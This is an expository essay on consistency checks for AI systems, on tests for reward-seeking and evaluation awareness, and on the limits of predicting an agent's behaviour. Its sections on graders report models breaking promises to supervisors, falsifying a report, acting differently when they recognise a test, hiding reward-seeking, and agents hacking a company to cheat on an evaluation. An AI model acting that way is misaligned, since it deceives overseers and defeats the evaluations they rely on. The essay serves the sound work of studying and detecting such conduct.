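In software testing, a "test oracle" is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Testers often have none, because people write programs to calculate things they don't know. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed a way round this in a 1998 report, reissued online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester builds new cases from the input and output of a case in which the program seemed to work.

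Suppose a route planner gives 412 km as the shortest way between two towns, on a map without one-way roads. The tester may not know whether that is right, but can ask for the return journey. If the planner now gives 430 km, the second route isn't the shortest. The tester can also add a road to the map and check that the shortest route doesn't get longer.

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the first journey the source test case, the return journey the follow-up test case, and the property linking them a metamorphic relation. Finding such relations requires knowledge of the problem. On a map with one-way roads, for example, the correct return journey could be longer, and a tester who overlooked this would report errors that do not exist.

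### Chess engines that contradict themselves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to systems that perform too well for people to grade their answers. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). No person can say what the right rating is, but a beginner knows some changes to the position that should not affect the rating.

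| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

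A shift of 0.5 is half the difference between a draw and a win. Rotating the board caused a shift this large in about 180 of the 200,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force mate. Searching eight times as many positions before answering reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still make errors that a novice could catch.

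### Forecasts that lose money for certain

Forecasts are hard to check for a different reason, since the answers don't exist yet. But probabilities have to obey rules, and a forecaster who breaks them can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to the event not happening. If the forecaster means these figures, 0.6 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and 0.5 is a fair price for one that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one pays out, so the bettor hands back 1 and keeps 0.1. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead, so the forecaster avoids a guaranteed loss only when they add up to exactly 1.

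Fluri and colleagues ran four such checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. On 175 pairs of a question and its negation, GPT-3.5 committed strong violations in 52.6 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 10.9 per cent. GPT-4 also did better with reworded questions, and with quantities that can move only one way, such as the men's 100-metre record. On Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other, GPT-4 was hardly better, with strong violations in 58.8 per cent of cases against 68.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. Chance variation in the answers explained little of this, since asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as asking reworded versions.

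These scores used a separate formula for each check, which makes them hard to compare. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced them with a common unit, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. They assumed a market whose prices move as the trader buys, so the trader can't keep betting at the original odds. If the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

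−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.6 and 0.5 this comes to about 0.01, well below the 0.1 of the fixed-price bet. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of 1 by 0.1, but its score is 0.057. The higher score is sensible because giving an event 1 per cent when the other answer implies 11 per cent is a much worse mistake than giving it 50 per cent when the other answer implies 40.

Paleka and colleagues tested language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on ten consistency checks, most using 500 sets of related questions each. The questions were about events that happened after the models' training data ended but before the test, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. On average, more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, particularly those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

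A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies seven of the ten checks, including negation and rewording, without using any information about the questions. It fails the rule that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. Passing all ten checks doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A forecaster that picked one detailed future and gave probability 1 to everything in it and 0 to everything else would pass them all, and could be wrong about nearly everything.

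### Whether behaviour depends on the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader's score is only a proxy for what a model's developers and users want. So if the model came to believe that the grader rewarded something other than what they want, its behaviour should not change to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

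Watching for cheating doesn't show whether a model is a reward-seeker. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a reward-seeker that sees how to fake a pass on a set of tests but does the work because it expects a grader to notice. An agent that spins in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game is cheating, but it has no notion of a grader.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore needed to change what a model believed about its grader. Stating the claim in the prompt worked badly, because models may disbelieve it or suspect a test. Instead, they trained the model on invented documents such as news articles, memos and textbooks, about 4,600 for each party whose preferences they described. The documents covered only what that party preferred, never how an AI system responded, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

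Their first version changed the preference of one party and looked for a change in behaviour. This was a plain test of invariance, and it failed on models that the researchers had themselves trained to please a known party. One of these, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it. The final design set two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents had the grader preferring style A and the developer preferring style B, and in a second copy the reverse. The measure is

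gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. The gap is positive if the grader has more influence on the model and negative if the developer has more. The requirement is now only that the gap not be positive, which is weaker than full invariance but much easier to interpret.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a run in which OpenAI trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They used three arbitrary choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Each combination required its own copy, making 36 per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the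 earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming problems but weaker or uncertain on some longer tasks.

The next test replaced coding style with honesty. The model can finish its task only by using a forbidden tool, and it gets access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

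| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its conduct changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership in that condition wanted the task finished. In one run from the other condition, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests failed, and wrote "This is explicit deception" before going ahead. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

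The method also worked fairly well on models whose leanings the researchers knew. On short programming problems, it correctly identified which party each of three models had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Redwood Research supplied two more models, which it had trained until they cheated on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2.

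The growth of the gap during training is better evidence than its size at any one point. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others, the gap would be larger at every checkpoint, but that alone would not make it grow. The gap could grow if later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned about them at greater length. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found none that accounted for the rise, though their evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks.

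### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo

In December 2026, vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3 as a course project and did not find the effect. Ai2's November 2025 announcement of this family of models, *Olmo 3*, stresses that outsiders can trace all of the training back to the data. That makes Olmo 3 a natural choice for a replication, since almost nobody outside OpenAI can examine the stages of o3's training.

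The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Højmark and colleagues compared stages within one long run of reinforcement learning, while vigji compared Olmo before and after that phase. Before that phase, Olmo had already learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, which may have fixed its habits. It probably also had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Vigji also trained small add-on sets of weights on the documents, whereas the o3 experiment adjusted all the weights. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues used add-ons for the Redwood models and still found an effect.

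vigji calls the outcome "good for Olmo's alignment". It may be, but a missing effect has two possible causes: the model doesn't care what its grader wants, or the documents never changed what it believed while working. In early trials by Højmark and colleagues, models could state the new "facts" when asked and then fail to use them in their code. It took many revisions of the recipe to fix this, and they warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model would be ambiguous for the same reason. A control would help to separate the two causes. If someone trained a copy of Olmo to please its grader, and the same documents then produced a large gap, the absence of one in the ordinary Olmo would mean a good deal more.

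### Whether behaviour depends on being tested

Designers also want a model to act the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens this invariant. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for any reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model has recognised that it is being tested.

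Developers report signs of such awareness in system cards, which they publish about new models. Højmark and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were not, and did so more as training went on. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward. These findings concern grading during training, so they do not show how often either model recognised a safety test. But the Fable 5 result is evidence that awareness affects what a model does, which counting suspicious remarks can't establish.

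*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* used five safety benchmarks to measure, stage by stage, how often the model's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1 per cent in the first phase of training. It rose substantially with training on example answers, collapsed with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-weight model, and the two versions compared differed in no other way.

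Reinforcement learning made Olmo mention tests more often, but vigji found no sign that it made Olmo favour its grader. Both can be true, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. However, the same post cites work by AISI and the company Goodfire which found that models that say they suspect a test get inflated safety scores.

Some invented figures show how large the distortion can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10 per cent of the rest. It classifies 80 per cent of actual tests and 5 per cent of real uses as tests. The misbehaviour rate will then be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10, or about 2.1 per cent, in testing and about 9.5 per cent in real use. If the model gets better at spotting tests and nothing else changes, the measured rate falls towards 0.1 per cent while the real rate stays the same, which looks to the designer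 like an improvement in safety.

This invariant is also harder to check than the others. A designer can test a chess engine by supplying a position and its mirror image. Here the follow-up case must be one that the model treats as real use, and if designers could reliably produce such cases, models recognising tests would not be a problem. Records of real use help, but they rarely contain the rare and dangerous situations that tests are meant to create. Højmark and colleagues suggest that invented documents could change models' beliefs about things other than graders, which might avoid the difficulty as long as training on such documents still changes what models believe.

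### What a clean record is worth

When Leela's testers exchanged the two sides' positions, none of the 400,000 results moved by more than 0.75. If the true rate of such failures were 3 in 400,000, a sample of that size would miss them all only 5 per cent of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This limit applies only to positions drawn from the same database of games, not to positions chosen to cause failures.

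Fluri and colleagues used a program to breed board positions, keeping those where Leela's ratings were most inconsistent, and compared these with randomly sampled positions at the same search depth. Rotating or reflecting the board never changed the rating of a random position by more than 1, the difference between a draw and a win, but one of the three breeding runs found a position where it did. The rating changed by more than 0.75 in 0.01 per cent of the random positions and in between 0.08 and 0.2 per cent of the bred ones, although changes of more than 0.05 were rarer among the bred positions.

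A model that predicted rulings on human rights cases gave a more worrying result. When researchers reworded a randomly chosen fact, the model's prediction changed only if it was already close to undecided. But rewording the fact the model attended to most changed half of its "no violation" predictions to "violation". The first test alone would have suggested that wording hardly mattered.

The researchers had to look inside the model to find that fact. The invariant refers only to inputs and outputs, but a thorough search for violations may also require access to the model's internals. Fluri and colleagues expect this need to become more common as models improve and the remaining failures get rarer.

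### When the check becomes the target

Correcting a model until it passes one check may make it fail others more often. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild form of correction by instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question first and then answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. The rise for Bayes' rule could easily be due to chance, as there were only 51 sets of questions.

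Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generates related questions, finds contradictions among its answers and adjusts the answers to remove them. It became more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Among forecasters not tuned for consistency, the more consistent ones had tended to be more accurate. Tuning for consistency made it a much weaker sign of accuracy, as usually happens when a measure becomes a target.

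A designer can build in some invariants instead of training the model to satisfy them. A program could ask the model for the probability of each statement and its negation, then divide each probability by the sum of the two, so that 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.545 and 0.455. A chess program could average the ratings of a position and its mirror image. These relations then hold for every input the program pairs correctly, including inputs nobody has tried, which training can't guarantee. But the forecasts and ratings may be as wrong as before, and passing the check is no longer evidence about the model's judgement.

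A designer cannot make a model indifferent to its grader by removing mentions of grading from the prompt, because the model's beliefs about its grader are in its weights. Training against reward-seeking is also difficult, because that training needs a grader too. If a reward-seeking model learns that this grader penalises signs of reward-seeking, it has reason to stop showing them, and it then gets the same reward as a model that has stopped seeking reward.

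The contrastive test avoids this for now, partly because it is new. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the test works only because no developer yet uses it in training and models therefore have not learned to discount the documents they are trained on. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether it will work on models that can detect planted beliefs. A developer who wants to continue using the test therefore has to keep it out of training and avoid choosing between training methods by their scores on it, since repeated selection would favour models that pass for the wrong reasons.

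## How far observed behaviour predicts new behaviour

A designer who releases a trained system has to predict what it will do in conditions that no test covered. As with Ashby's sealed boxes, the designer can't do this from past behaviour without some further assumption. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the system chooses its actions using a model of the world, and work out how much its past behaviour limits what it can do next.

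### Assumptions and the preference gap

They make three assumptions about the system, which they call the agent:

1. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of its world, in which each variable depends on other variables and on unobserved factors. The agent need not store this model in any recognisable form, as long as the model accounts for its choices.
2. In the training environment, the model gives the correct probability of every outcome of every action. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
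3. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its model, and the observer knows what the utility is. Utility runs from 0 to 1.

The observer also has to know how often each outcome follows each action in training, including actions the agent rarely takes.

Now suppose that conditions change. For two actions d and d*, the preference gap is

Δ = expected utility of d − expected utility of d*

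where both values come from the agent's model of the new conditions. The observer doesn't know that model, but can calculate the lowest value of Δ among all the models that fit the record. If even the lowest value is above zero, the agent prefers d whichever of these models it has, so it will not choose d*. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action in this way, and strongly predictable if only one action remains. Weak predictability is already valuable if the excluded action is the dangerous one.

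### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that prescribes one of two treatments, here called A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI is now to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Two of the models that the AI might have are these:

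| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | What cures them in training | What cures them on the second drug, by Model 1 | By Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

In training, A cures two types in five and B cures three in five, so an AI with either model prescribes B. On the second drug, Model 1 gives A a 20 per cent success rate and B 80 per cent, so the AI still prescribes B. Model 2 gives A 80 per cent and B 40 per cent, so the AI switches to A. Both models match the training record perfectly, and no amount of additional data from the same environment would distinguish them.

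The bounds on the preference gap come from splitting the patients into two groups. For the 40 per cent who were already at level 1, the drug changes nothing, so their results in training still apply. B cures all of them, and A cures half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients. The other 60 per cent were never at level 1 in training, so a model can assign them any outcome. The worst case for B is that A cures all of these patients and B cures none:

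lowest gap of B over A = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

Model 2 is this worst case. Reversing the roles gives

lowest gap of A over B = 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8

Both values are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record still narrowed the possibilities, since each bound would be −1 with no data. Bellot and colleagues also prove that their test for a change of this kind is exact. Whenever it fails to exclude an action, two models fit the record but differ on that action, so no analysis of the same data could exclude it.

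The test succeeds when training and the new conditions overlap enough. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients had been at level 1, and that the level 1 patients cured by B made up 70 per cent of all patients, while those cured by A made up 30 per cent. B's overall cure rate would then exceed A's by at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not prescribe A. This would hold even if the AI reliably picked the better treatment only when the two differed by more than 0.1. If it needed a difference of 0.3, the observer could not be sure.

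### More environments and vaguer changes

Observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. Suppose the new conditions fix blood pressure and diet at particular values, and only 20 per cent of patients in training had both values. The observer knows nothing about the other 80 per cent. If the agent also trained in a hospital that put everyone on that diet, and half of its patients had that blood pressure, the unknown share falls to 50 per cent.

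By contrast, when the observer and the agent know that something will change but not how, the record doesn't show which action the agent will prefer. Bellot and colleagues prove that the lowest gap between any two actions is then −1, whatever the record contains. For example, if all anyone knows is that blood pressure will work differently in the next hospital, the AI's model of that hospital could favour any treatment.

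Partial information about the new conditions helps somewhat. Suppose the next hospital has older patients, 90 per cent of whom are at level 1, and the AI has this figure. For patients at level 1, the lower bounds are −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B. This calculation isn't exact, so the AI may be more predictable than these bounds suggest.

### Fairness and harm in the agent's own model

An observer might also want to know whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. Under the counterfactual definition used by Bellot and colleagues, a decision is fair to a person if the agent's model would give the same expected utility had that person belonged to another group. An observer can infer almost nothing about this from behaviour. If a decision works out well for 70 per cent of one group, the agent may believe that the same people would have done anywhere from 70 points worse to 30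 points better as members of the other group. Results from the other group don't help, because its members may differ in other ways that matter. The range always includes zero, so no record of behaviour can establish that the agent considers a decision unfair, and it is always 100 points wide, so no record can establish that the agent considers the decision nearly fair either. The earlier analysis of the grade predictor could reach a conclusion about fairness only because it assumed a causal diagram.

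Harm is easier to bound because the observer knows the success rate of every action. The harm of prescribing A when B is the default is the share of patients whom B would have cured but A does not. In training, B cures 60 per cent of patients and A cures 40 per cent, so the harm is at least 20 per cent, even if B would also have cured everyone whom A cures. It is at most 60 per cent, because B cures no more than that. These bounds follow from the paper's definition of harm, but the formula printed with its theorem must contain a mistake, because it gives a harm of 100 per cent for two treatments that always work.

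### Approximate models and proxy goals

Real agents will not meet the assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues first let the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of up to 0.1 for each treatment. The lower bounds in the medical example loosen from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They found these values by drawing random models within this distance and keeping the most extreme results, which can miss the worst case. Shifting a tenth of the probability in the least favourable way gives lower bounds of −0.6 and −0.9.

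The AI may also have learned a proxy for recovery instead of recovery. If it counts at least 90 per cent of the patients who really recover as recovered, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds return to −1. Even if the AI counted every recovered patient correctly, the bound for B over A would be only −0.6, because it might also count patients who are still ill as recovered.

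The analysis doesn't cover agents that don't maximise utility in the sense it assumes, such as an AI trained never to take certain actions, whatever their utility. The causal models also exclude feedback loops. Bellot and colleagues point out that if an observer asks a language model what it would do under the new conditions, its answer might not match its behaviour.

### Recovering a world model from competent behaviour

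More encouragingly, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can reconstruct how an environment works from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals in it. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must see the current state, accept goals as instructions and always respond to the same goal and history in the same way. For every goal with up to n successive steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

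The method asks the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability p. The observer tells a robot to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first move must signal which goal it is attempting, and a competent robot picks the likelier one. If it picks "more than 69" when k is 69 but "at most 70" when k is 70, then p is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete table of the environment's probabilities.

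If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The door goals have about 201 steps, because the robot has to reach the door, push it and observe the result each time. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate gives an error of at most 0.145. But for a rare event with P = 0.001 and the same δ of 0.1, the error can be 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the condition without having an accurate estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

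An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need to know any of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that chooses perfectly for every immediate goal whatever the probabilities are, so one cannot infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

In the experiments, the agents did not meet the competence condition, because they failed completely at some goals of every length tested. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they see only in part. It also requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals.

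The condition is still hard to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit as goals get arbitrarily long. Small losses compound, so an agent that loses 1 per cent of its remaining chance of success at each step has only about 5 per cent of its original chance after 300 steps.

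Lu and colleagues certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For goals of 100 steps, their method guarantees an error of at most 0.67 percentage points on a certified transition, compared with 5.31 under the earlier bound. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. It often got stuck going in circles when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at uncertified transitions. But certification requires the tester to know the true probability of each transition, or have a good estimate of it. A designer can therefore use the method to check whether an agent knows something the designer already knows, but not to discover its other beliefs. Lu and colleagues also show that when an agent performs poorly, one can always construct a false model of the world under which the same behaviour would count as competent.

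### Why a recovered model may not settle the medical case

The positive theorem is consistent with the medical example because the theorem recovers only the probabilities of what follows each action in the environment as it is, and these are all the same in Models 1 and 2. Richens and colleagues point out that such probabilities may not determine how variables that change together affect one another, and an agent doesn't need to know this to reach new goals in a familiar environment. The agent does need to know it if someone changes how the environment works.

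An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers that case. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains it with another choice between two treatments. The observer varies the share of patients who have some hidden trait and finds the share at which the agent switches treatments. At that share, the two treatments have equal expected utility under the agent's model, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the agent stays nearly optimal under a large enough family of such changes, these equations determine its causal model of everything that affects its utility.

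This method would distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. Suppose the AI must give all patients the same treatment, and the observer tells it what share of them take the second drug. With Model 1, it prescribes B whatever the share, while with Model 2 it switches to A once the share passes one third, the share at which both treatments have an expected success rate of about 53 per cent.

But the observer has now seen the AI respond to the change whose effect they wanted to predict. This is useful if the trial is a simulation run before deployment, provided the AI doesn't recognise the simulation as a test and act differently. The theorem also assumes unlimited, exact observations of the agent's choices. *Math for AI safety* lists the number of experiments needed in practice as an open problem.

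### Preferences and errors

All of these methods for recovering a model take the agent's goal as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about the goal if the agent might reason badly. They wanted to infer human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

They represent the agent as a reward function R, which scores actions in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. The observer knows the complete policy π and looks for a pair that produces it, p(R) = π. For any reward function at all, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. An AI that prescribes B to everyone could therefore be:

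- an AI that wants patients to recover and chooses well;
- an AI that wants them to stay ill and always picks the action its own goal ranks lowest;
- an AI that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

An AI that cures patients might want to cure them and reason well, or it might want to harm them and reason so badly that it cures them instead. Watching the AI in more environments would not show which explanation is right, because each can fit its whole policy, including what it would do in environments nobody has observed. The difference would matter if a developer improved the AI's reasoning. An AI that wants to cure patients would go on curing them, while one that wants to harm them would start doing so.

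Preferring the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a planner paired with a reward, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the policy alone. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy gives a planner that ignores its reward, so such empty explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

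The argument that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the empty ones is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it by noting how much detail a description of human biases needs. The sign reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture, but it does require a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

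People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Researchers who model travel make such assumptions too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains that choices reveal what people value only relative to assumptions about their options, their information and what happens next. A commuter who takes a slow bus may like buses or may not know about the train. If the analyst leaves the commuter's information out of the model, the estimated preference for buses will include any effect of not knowing about the train.

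*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how goals relate to behaviour from cases in which the goals are known. A developer could train several models towards known goals, record how each behaves, and use the results to interpret a new model. Instead of making an assumption about how agents plan, the developer would assume that the new model turns goals into behaviour in the same way as the others.

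### What the extra assumptions buy

Richens and colleagues arrange these problems in a triangle of goal, world model and policy. Planning works out the policy from the goal and the world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the world model, and their own theorem recovers the world model from the policy and the goal. An observer who has only the policy is missing both the goal and the world model, like the engineer with the widening pipe, who had one equation for two unknown pressures.

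In the medical example, we can compare what different assumptions supply:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap of B over A | Lowest gap of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI's model | −1 | −1 |
| Known goal, and a model that is right about training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Known goal, and a model that is approximately right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A model that is right, and a proxy that counts 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
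| Known goal, a model that is right, and blood pressure unrelated to other causes of recovery | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the last row produces a prediction. If nothing else that affects recovery is linked to blood pressure, the patients who were at level 1 in training are representative of everyone. A cures half of them and B cures all, so the AI will prescribe B. Bellot and colleagues analyse a weaker version of this assumption, which holds only among patients who share some third characteristic. They prove that it tightens the bounds but may not be enough to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

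This assumption about blood pressure plays the same role as a closure assumption, and it is just as easy to get wrong. Neither Model 1 nor Model 2 satisfies it, though both fit the training record, and an AI with Model 2 would do the opposite of what the assumption implies. The assumption is also harder to check than a pressure in a pipe. A medical trial could measure how blood pressure affects patients' recovery, but the prediction depends on what the AI's model contains. Unless the AI also learns from the trial, its model may still be wrong.

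An assumption about the AI's goal is even harder to check. If the AI's goal and way of planning are known, testing more prescriptions could expose a wrong assumption about its model. But no set of prescriptions can show whether the AI has a goal and pursues it competently, or has the opposite goal and perversely acts against it. Evidence for choosing between these has to come from elsewhere, such as how developers trained the system or what researchers find inside it.

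## Whether the comparison holds, premise by premise

If designers of trained systems are to have their own control-volume analysis, those systems must meet the conditions that make a boundary analysis sound for pumps and rotors. The argument needs one premise for each condition:

1. Some balance or bound links what a trained system does to what crosses its boundary.
2. Designers can measure the quantities in that relation from outside.
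3. The relation holds for any policy that training might produce.
4. Measuring the system's behaviour does not change it.
5. Results for separate systems add up to a result for systems that work together.
6. So few unknowns remain that designers can measure them, or assume values and check them.
7. Designers can therefore predict or limit what a trained system does without understanding its inside.

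Most of these conditions hold naturally for a pump, but designers of trained systems have to build them in case by case. The five kinds of tool differ greatly in how fully they achieve this.

| Condition | Influence diagrams | Goodhart results | Accounts of training | Behavioural invariants | Prediction bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance or bound | Can rule out a gain, but give no amounts | Bound on harm for quantilizers and best-of-n selection | Identity only | A requirement that the system may break | Bound on the agent's preferences |
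| Measurable from outside | Partly, from code and facts about the world | Common harms, but not rare errors | Common traits only | Yes, without an answer key | Outcomes, but not the goal |
| Valid for any policy | Yes for the training signal, no for the system's aims | Yes for the bound, no for measured curves | Yes for the identity, no for forecasts | Only if designers build the relation in | Only for agents that maximise a known utility |
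| Unaffected by measurement | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Assumed |
| Combines | Only through a joint diagram | Factors multiply over steps | Pressures add up within one update | No | Not shown |
| Few unknowns left | No, every arrow's strength is open | Yes for the bound, which needs one rate of harm | No | No, untried inputs remain | No, the agent's own model remains |

The bound on harm comes closest to a control-volume result. Influence diagrams are the only tool that a system can't spoil by recognising a test, because the analyst draws them without observing the system.

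### Whether anything constrains conduct as momentum constrains flow

Some bounds on behaviour hold for any model. For example, picking the best of ten answers multiplies the expected harm by at most ten, whatever proxy is used to pick. But someone has to measure the original rate of harm, because no law of behaviour determines it. Momentum constrains a pump because water can gain momentum only from something that loses it. Nothing comparable limits lying, so a model can tell a thousand truths without becoming less able to tell more, and it can lie more without anyone else lying less. The quantities that training conserves describe the relative sizes of the model's weights and do not affect its answers.

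Designers can, however, put a conserved quantity at the boundary themselves. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a prepaid account of £500 that only staff can top up. The balance equals the money paid in minus the money paid out, so the agent can't spend more than £500 without a top-up. Limits on computing time or outgoing messages work in the same way. These are real balance equations, and they hold for any policy the agent might have learned. But they limit only how much an agent does. Spending £50 on printer paper leaves the same balance as spending it on the ingredients of a poison.

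The limit also fails if the agent can get through the boundary. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Water can burst a pipe, but it doesn't search for the weakest joint. A designer who relies on a spending limit therefore also assumes that the agent can't break the software enforcing it, and that assumption becomes less likely to hold as agents get better at hacking.

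### What totals hide

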